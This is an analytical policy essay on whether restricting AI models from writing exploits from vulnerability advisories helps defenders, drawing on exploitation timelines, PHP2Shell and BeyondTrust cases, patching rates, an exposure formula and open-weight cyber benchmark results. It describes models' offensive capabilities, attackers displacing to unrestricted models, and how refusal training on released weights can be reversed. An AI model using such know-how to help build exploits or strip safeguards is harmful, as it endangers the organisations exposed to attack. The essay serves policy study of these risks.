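|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, 2025 | 127 | 884 |
| Exploited flaws, 2026 | 141 in eight months | 495 in six months |
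| Change in the monthly rate | Up about 67% | Up about 12% |
| Exploited flaws as a share of disclosures, 2026 | 0.23% | 1.4% |

VulnCheck gathers reports from many sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources, including firms that protect WordPress sites, were each the first to report an exploited flaw. A third of the flaws were in content management systems like WordPress. VulnCheck also adds a flaw when evidence of an attack first appears, however old the flaw is, while Google's 0.23% covers only flaws disclosed in 2026.

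VulnCheck's best-known result may reflect a change in the age of the flaws it counts rather than faster attackers. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a longer version of Garrity's report, shows that flaws more than two years old made up 26% of the 2025 list but only 19% of the 2026 list. Without them, the median would be about a month in both years.

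In all of 2025, VulnCheck recorded 80 flaws that attackers first used between one and 31 days after publication. It recorded 75 in half of 2026, so the monthly rate nearly doubled, which is consistent with Google's estimate of growth in n-days. Garrity describes early exploitation as steady, at roughly 200 flaws, because that figure also includes flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication, and that group shrank slightly. The number of new CVE records also grew by 45% in six months, so attackers had more flaws to choose from.

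The same data roughly indicate what a 30-day wait for exploit help could cover. The first known attack came in the month after publication for only about 15% of the flaws on the 2026 list. Attackers had already used 23% by the day of publication, and the first evidence of attacks on the other 61% came more than a month after publication. Evidence can surface long after an attack, though, so attackers probably first used some of that 61% within the first month.

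Other sources report much shorter times. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. CISA's list is much smaller than VulnCheck's, and it included 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its decoy servers. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploits, put the average time to exploit at under 20 hours. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) repeated that figure but cited a critic who doubts its relevance.

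These counts record attacks and roughly when someone noticed them, so they can't show that a language model read an advisory. The attacker may have worked from the patch, a published proof of concept or private research, with or without a model. Google says only that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches, announcements and exploit code.

Individual cases provide better evidence. In August 2026 an attacker began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut print servers four days after their disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, thinks the attacker probably used AI tools to build and test the exploits. The patch-analysis framework that Google found in November is another sign, and Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software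 update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026) reports that an AI looking for n-days (flaws that are already public) reads the software maker's notes on a change as well as the code.

### CVE-2026-1731

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control other people's computers. On 6 February 2026 it disclosed a flaw that let an outsider run commands on its servers without logging in, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Attackers exploit BeyondTrust CVE-2026-1731 within hours of PoC release*. An AI agent built by the security firm Hacktron had found the flaw.

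Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. CISA added the flaw to its list on 13 February.

Rapid7 published a full technical analysis and a proof of concept on 10 February, the fourth day, so the dates don't show whether the first group used the advisory, the patch or Rapid7's code. Defused Cyber, another security firm, told Help Net Security that every exploit it had seen so far relied on a script for Nuclei, a common scanning tool (*Hackers probe, exploit newly patched BeyondTrust RCE flaw (CVE-2026-1731)*, 2026). This looks more like attackers copying shared code than several agents each building an exploit from the advisory. Some attackers may also have known where to look, because Chinese state hackers had used a flaw in the same part of the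 program in 2024.

A model that refused to turn the advisory into an exploit could have slowed the first group, if that group depended on the model. The later groups could simply run published code. Defenders had less than a week, but the case is weak evidence that limits on models would have given them longer.

### PHP2Shell

About 70% of the websites whose programming language is known use PHP. In August 2026 researchers at Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two critical flaws in it that could let an outsider take over a web server. The PHP Foundation planned to release the fix on 22 October, but information about the flaws leaked two days earlier, according to the foundation's explanation as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The timeline draws mainly on *PHP2Shell* (2026), an analysis by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, and on Infosecurity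 Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working |
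| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several further exploit attempts |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, releases software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 13:34 | GitHub publishes the advisories |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixed versions |

The leak was at least partly accidental. A consultant who posted the numbers on the Hacker News forum later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026).

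Attackers were active before there was an advisory for any model to read. By the release, more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after PHP2Shell. The names don't prove that the tools worked, and Amazon couldn't tell whether the early attempts would have succeeded against real systems.

Exploitation attempts rose sharply after publication. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. The advisory, patch and publicity came out together, so it is impossible to tell from the surge how much the advisory's text contributed. Not all the traffic was hostile. Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their names by midday on 22 October, and about a third carried labels identifying them as defensive checks. Fastly could not say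 whether anyone had written the tools with AI.

Many organisations protected themselves by going offline before they could patch. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), these included the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services, parts of Wikipedia and the Australian government's cybersecurity website, which carried the official guidance on the flaws.

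Three weeks later, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The best-documented campaign compromised 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) explains that an exploit built for one server rarely works on another because their memory layouts differ. The firm that uncovered the firewall campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Hacktron, which sells AI security tools, also reports that frontier models could adapt an exploit to a new server in hours. If so, adapting the exploit was the work a developer could usefully have had its models refuse, since the advisory gave attackers only the first part of what they needed.

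Security teams also lost time checking hundreds of broken exploits, probably written with AI, that appeared after the patches.

A third example from the same month fits the argument for restriction better. Plex, which makes software for streaming films from a home computer, fixed four flaws in early August. No known attacks followed for more than two months. Attackers then began exploiting the flaws around 17 October, a day after a researcher published a write-up. Plex's server is closed-source, so attackers may have learned more from the write-up than they would have from one about an open-source program. But a detailed write-up usually contains more than an advisory, so this example doesn't show that an advisory alone would have had the same effect.

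### How fast owners patch

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 websites that were not yet showing the fixed release for their PHP branch on 22 October. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 95.6% of the sites had the fix two days after its release. On cloud servers, where each owner installs updates, the figure was 12.5% after two days and 22.7% after two weeks. IPinfo relied on the version each server reported, and some systems install a fix without changing the version number, so the true figures are probably higher.

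IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Censys, which scans the internet, found that about 9.9 million of 42.3 million vulnerable PHP services had moved to a fixed version by 26 October. Of the services that revealed their version, more than half ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which PHP issued no finished release. Patching peaked on 22 and 23 October at about 4.3 million upgrades each day, then dropped sharply, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). More than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November.

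Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that the median time to patch flaws in general had grown by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The earlier median was 32 days, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), so it is now about 43. Attackers began 31% of the breaches in the study by exploiting flaws.

The measurements are easier to compare as halving times, meaning how long it takes for half of the unpatched systems to receive the fix.

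| What the figure covers | Share patched | Approximate halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Websites on managed hosting (IPinfo) | 95.6% two days after the fix | Less than half a day |
| Exposed machines that the security firm Wiz tracks (Hacktron) | 67% after a week | 4 days |
| PHP services worldwide (IT-Administrator) | 23% after five days | 12 days |
| Websites on cloud servers (IPinfo) | 22.7% after two weeks | 5 weeks |
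| Organisations in Verizon's study (Tenable) | Half after about 43 days | 43 days |

Patching was slow long before AI. Eric Rescorla's 2003 study *Security Holes... Who Cares?* tracked web servers after the announcement of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than two-thirds were still vulnerable after two weeks. In 2026, a similar share of cloud websites, 77%, showed no PHP fix after two weeks.

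### A calculation with invented numbers

A restriction could slow attackers by making it harder to build an exploit, but could also slow defenders who use a model to understand and install the fix. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these effects compare.

Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched systems receive the fix every H days. The share still unpatched on day t is then 0.5^(t/H). Suppose also that attackers have a working exploit from day T onwards. Adding up the unpatched share for every day after T gives the average number of days each system is open to attack:

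exposure = (H / ln 2) × 0.5^(T/H)

If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days and an exploit appears on day 1, average exposure is 42.3 days per system. A restriction that delays the exploit to day 5 cuts this by about 9%, to 38.6 days. But if the restriction also slows patching so that the halving time becomes 35 days, exposure rises to 45.7 days. The four-day delay therefore reduces exposure only if the halving time stays below about 32.6 days.

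The balance differs for faster and slower owners.

| Halving time (H) | Exposure, exploit on day 1 | Exposure, exploit on day 5 | Halving time that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6.3 days | 3.6 days | 7.1 days |
| 30 days | 42.3 days | 38.6 days | 32.6 days |
| 120 days | 172.1 days | 168.2 days | 122.7 days |

A four-day delay reduces each system's exposure by at most four days. For owners who patch within days, that is a large share of their exposure, and only a big slowdown in patching would cancel the benefit. For owners who take months to patch, it makes almost no difference. The owners who most need protection therefore gain the least from a short delay, at least in relative terms.

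Changes in patching speed affect exposure more than changes of a few days in T. If we use Verizon's medians for H, the increase from 32 to 43 days adds about 16 days of exposure per system when the exploit arrives on day 5, which is more than four times what the restriction saved at H = 30.

### What the calculation leaves out

Exposure does not always lead to harm. Attackers never use most flaws, and PHP2Shell showed that even millions of attempts can produce few break-ins. The formula also treats all systems alike, although a hospital is a more attractive target than a forgotten blog. It ignores temporary protections, such as turning off calendar import in Ferrywren or taking a website offline.

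The formula assumes a steady patching rate, but the cloud websites in IPinfo's study were patched faster in the first two days than in the next twelve, when the halving time was nearly ten weeks. Some owners never patch, so their systems' exposure is infinite in this calculation. A more realistic version would give each group its own rate and stop counting after, say, a year.

*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), by Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, used data on real attacks and found that attacks spiked after a previously unknown flaw was patched, then gradually declined. If attackers still behave this way, the days just after a patch are more dangerous than later ones, and delaying exploits by four days would prevent more harm than the formula suggests. However, the study's data are about twenty years old, and VulnCheck's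 figures suggest that the first known attack on many flaws now comes after more than a month.

The formula also treats T and H as independent, although attacks can speed up patching. Rescorla saw a second round of patching after a worm began exploiting the OpenSSL flaw. In IPinfo's data, the number of control panels reachable from the internet fell from 1,324 to 131 in about a month after attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, because owners disconnected them. A restriction that delayed the first visible attack might therefore also delay some owners' response.

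Finally, the calculation uses the same T for every attacker. A restriction on one company's models would delay only the attackers who rely on them, so the average delay would be shorter than calculated.

### Whether a language model speeds up patching

How much a restriction would harm defenders depends on how much their models shorten H, and the evidence on this is indirect. The Verizon median got worse in a year when models improved quickly. The number of urgent flaws also grew that year, so this doesn't show that AI slows patching, but it does suggest that any help from AI has not yet been enough to offset the extra work.

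A model that reads advisories would do little to speed up patching on many systems. Managed hosting companies updated almost every site without the owners doing anything. Of the cloud sites that stayed unpatched, most were already running old software before the flaw appeared, and two-thirds were at least four releases behind. Owners who have forgotten about a server will not ask a model about its advisories, so restricting the model would not slow their patching.

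Teams that are trying to keep up have more to lose. Alpine Linux, which makes a small Linux distribution, twice failed to patch its own GitLab server in October. It first chose version 19.3.4 by mistake instead of the patched 19.3.5. Later it moved to a fixed version, but GitLab applied the necessary repair only in its official packages, and Alpine used a different build. A model comparing the advisory with the installed version would probably have caught the first mistake, but it might have missed the second unless it also knew how Alpine had built the software.

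Defenders also face delays unrelated to reading the advisory. A hospital whose firewall contains PHP has to wait for the firewall's maker to release a fix. A week after the PHP release, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might be affected and was still investigating 354 of them. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that for many teams the hardest part was confirming that they were safe after patching, because version numbers and outside scans gave misleading results. A working test would have helped, and developers remove that kind of help when they make models refuse to write exploits.

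A model may save defenders the most time by sorting advisories. The NVD published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average. If attackers used 0.23% of them, about 40 a month would be urgent, though nobody knows in advance which ones. An attacker can pick one promising flaw and ignore the rest, but a defender has to consider every flaw in the software it runs. A model could match new advisories to a hospital's systems each morning.

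Rushed patching can also cause problems. The US Director of National Intelligence said in November that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network. If a model's recommendation led a hospital to install the Ferrywren update sooner, the hospital would reduce its exposure but would still need time to check that its appointment system worked afterwards.

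A trial could measure how much a model that reads advisories helps defenders. Researchers would send the same advisories to similar hospital teams, give only some of them the model, and record when each system was fixed and whether anything broke. A third group could use a model that reads advisories but refuses to write exploits, which would show how much of any gain depends on exploit writing, the ability attackers also want.

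## What restriction achieves when other models are unrestricted

When one company's model refuses to help attackers, they can turn to another company's. Opponents of restriction conclude that a limit adopted by only some developers mostly moves attackers to less restricted models, while honest users lose help. Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes close to this argument in *Import AI 465*. He writes that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies whose services someone can control, for example with classifiers or identity checks. Releasing the weights of a model as capable as Kimi K3 undoes that assumption.

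The main reply to the objection that other models are unrestricted comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the institute regards this gap as time for defenders who can use the strongest closed models to prepare before the same abilities are available without safeguards.

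### What each side would have to show

Restricting a model does little to prevent a given kind of attack if attackers can get an unrestricted model that can already carry it out, even if that model is less capable than the restricted one. Restriction can still help by giving defenders extra time, but only if the restricted model is clearly better at the task, safeguards keep most attackers away from it, and defenders use that time.

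Nobody seems to have counted how many attackers switch models after a refusal. The best-documented switch was by a defender, Hugging Face, which moved to GLM-5.2. Cisco Talos thought most organisations could not have done the same, and many attackers would have similar trouble. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An ordinary home computer can't run a model that large, so an attacker would have to rent powerful servers or pay a company that hosts it. The host could screen requests, but hosts may differ in whether and how they do so.

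People who object that attackers will use another model also need to say how large a gap between models would make a restriction worthwhile. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes the same difficulty in the debate over slowing AI development in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace. "Attackers will use another model" could become permanent in the same way, because some less restricted model will always exist.

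### The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it and before its weights were public, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, starts from known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The other, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average ExploitBench score for the US models.

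| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| V8 flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to do so and gave it initial network access.

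The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, it was deliberately built with a route through it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. TechInformed adds that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full capabilities, so comparing those models with Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of what a restriction withholds. In July, an attacker who could not get past the US companies' safeguards and turned to Kimi K3 would have had a model that produced no full V8 exploits instead of one that produced about 20. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced requests,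 so the safeguards made a large difference for people without special access.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a separate test of a copy of the model that Irregular ran itself. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It solved nothing in a harder set that requires new research on real targets. It was particularly good at adapting publicly known exploit techniques to awkward conditions. That is much of what an attacker wants from a model that has just read an advisory. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability over a long operation. If so, keeping security texts out of a model's training would do little to widen the gap.

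The Decoder suggests that restrictions on closed models may also hold back their rivals. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attacks, so any answers Moonshot collected would have contained few exploits. That would explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on exploits. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have done less training on security at that stage.

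### How many months open models trail

UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short security tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier. The estimate was published before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights.

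UK AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden improvement of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to get their best possible performance.

Neither institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro in the month since Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The available figures are Moonshot's own, which ITHome reprinted.

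| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 54.4 | 74.7 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| *ExploitGym* | 15.0 | 20.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score is close to the average of the leading US models in July. Its *ExploitGym* score is higher than Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 of 898 flaws). By this measure, an ability that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April was available for anyone to download about seven months later.

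These comparisons are rough because testers may have allowed different amounts of time or computing, and Maier points out that Moonshot took its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. But seven months fits the upper end of UK AISI's range. K3.1 Pro also more than doubled K3's ExploitBench score in about three months, even with the security material removed from its later training, which weakens the idea that closed models' refusals hold back rivals for long.

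*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability instead of security skills. For each open model, Raschka found the first closed model to reach the same score on a combined index and counted the days between them. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

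### Which flaws the delay protects

An attacker can use whichever open model exists on the day the advisory comes out, so open models' four-month lag behind closed ones does not give the hospital four months to install Ferrywren 4.2.1. The lag helps only with flaws that the best closed models can exploit and the best open ones cannot.

Ferrywren's flaw is probably not one of these. CVE-GENIE used OpenAI models from April 2025 to reproduce most of the code-library flaws it tried. If open models were then six to ten months behind, they would have reached a similar level by early 2026. An attacker would still need to build a system like CVE-GENIE around the model, but restricting closed models would not prevent that.

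The delay could help a lot with harder flaws. We can use the exposure formula to calculate its maximum benefit by assuming that every attacker depends on a model and that open models catch up after 120 days.

| Halving time of unpatched systems | Exposure, exploit on day 1 | Exposure, exploit on day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6.3 days | Almost none |
| 30 days | 42.3 days | 2.7 days |
| 120 days | 172.1 days | 86.6 days |

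A hospital group that patches half its remaining systems every 30 days would avoid about 94% of its exposure, compared with 9% for the four-day delay considered earlier. Even slow owners would avoid half of theirs. The real benefit would be smaller, because skilled people write exploits without help and sometimes publish them. Once Rapid7 released its code for the BeyondTrust flaw, for example, no company could have kept that code from attackers by refusing to provide it.

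The flaws that only the strongest models can exploit tend to be in well-defended software. Some of it, such as Chrome, updates itself, so its users gain little from a longer delay. Restriction makes more sense for operating systems, which are hard to attack and which a hospital may leave unpatched for months. But K3.1 Pro solved most of Moonshot's test, which included recent flaws in the Linux kernel, so open models may already have closed much of the gap with the strongest models when they have the source code and a hint.

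Some attackers would choose an open model even if no model refused them. UK AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but someone who wants to try hundreds of advisories against easy targets may still prefer many cheap attempts to a few with a stronger model.

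The value of the delay also depends on what defenders do with it. UK AISI says the benefit goes to defenders with access to the strongest closed models. The hospital would probably not qualify for the tiers that include exploit development, but software vendors and security firms might, and they could find and fix flaws on its behalf. If the safeguards block those firms too, the delay goes unused.

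### After the weights are public

A company that releases its model's weights has fewer ways to restrict the model. According to UK AISI, it can't monitor use, block requests with classifiers, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI also notes that people who have the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse. In the institute's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this made little difference to the results.

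Rules on use therefore stop working once a model's weights are released, and the developer's lasting influence is over what the model learned before then. Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data, with limited effect. Someone else can also train a released model further and restore an ability that filtering reduced. K3.1 Pro's licence allows anyone to modify and fine-tune the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the licence's two conditions concern large businesses' revenue and the display of the model's name.

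A developer can also choose when to release a model's weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. UK AISI and CAISI used a similar interval in July to test Kimi K3. A few months would give outside testers time for more than a preliminary assessment, and vendors time to look for the flaws the model could find. But the developer would lose some of its advantage over rivals who release sooner.

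Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models that were already public. This comparison understates what the release changed, because Anthropic and OpenAI block ordinary users from using much of their models' exploit skill, while anyone who can run K3.1 Pro can use all of its skill.

Attackers' ability to switch models also limits what Moonshot's own restraint achieves. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test, so an attacker who wanted the skill that Moonshot removed could have found it in DeepSeek's model. If every developer makes this comparison, each can truthfully say that its release adds little, while the skill available to everyone keeps rising.

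### Routes to a common rule

A rule that all leading developers followed would answer much of the displacement objection. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already have cyber thresholds, but each company wrote its own. An agreement among the six would cover the strongest closed models and at least one open-weight developer, Amazon. It would leave out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose open models did best in these tests.

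Clark summarises a broader proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. A US standards body, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, would design tests for frontier models in areas that affect national security. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement could later become law and a starting point for international standards. Such a body could test how well a model turns an advisory into an exploit. It would assess the model's abilities, so companies would still choose whether to filter advisories.

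China has gone further towards binding rules. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The Indian Express reported that the draft would ban exports of AI malware generators and require licences for flaw-finding tools. The draft would also cover the weights of very capable models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on various measures. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts them over the size threshold.

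On paper, China's draft export controls could cover the open models attackers might turn to, but the draft has large exceptions. China's commerce ministry said that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that exports involving open-source development could get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk notes that the first exception gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministries required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, but it is unclear how that applies to publishing weights. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the announcement.

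China's draft export controls would have little effect on advisories. They govern what leaves the country, so a Chinese developer could still train on the whole CVE catalogue and let its models read any notice. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the limits on large models apply to those trained on "important data", which the country's internet regulator defines as information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked. Published advisories are already public, so they cannot leak. The licence requirement for AI tools that find flaws might matter more, but it is unclear whether it would apply to a general model that is good at finding them.

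The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to addressing training data. It lists cyber offence, including automated discovery of flaws and generation of exploits, among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, and it gives filtering training data as one example of a safety measure. The example is general, and developers choose which measures suit their models. A company could therefore follow the code without removing any CVE records, or cite it as a reason to remove them all.

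NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, revised in January 2025, is voluntary and emphasises marginal risk, a measure close to uplift. By that measure, filtering out advisories is hard to justify, because anyone can read them and supply them to an open model. Limiting exploit writing is easier to justify for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which scored about twice as high as K3.1 Pro on *ExploitGym*, than for a model no better than those available to download.
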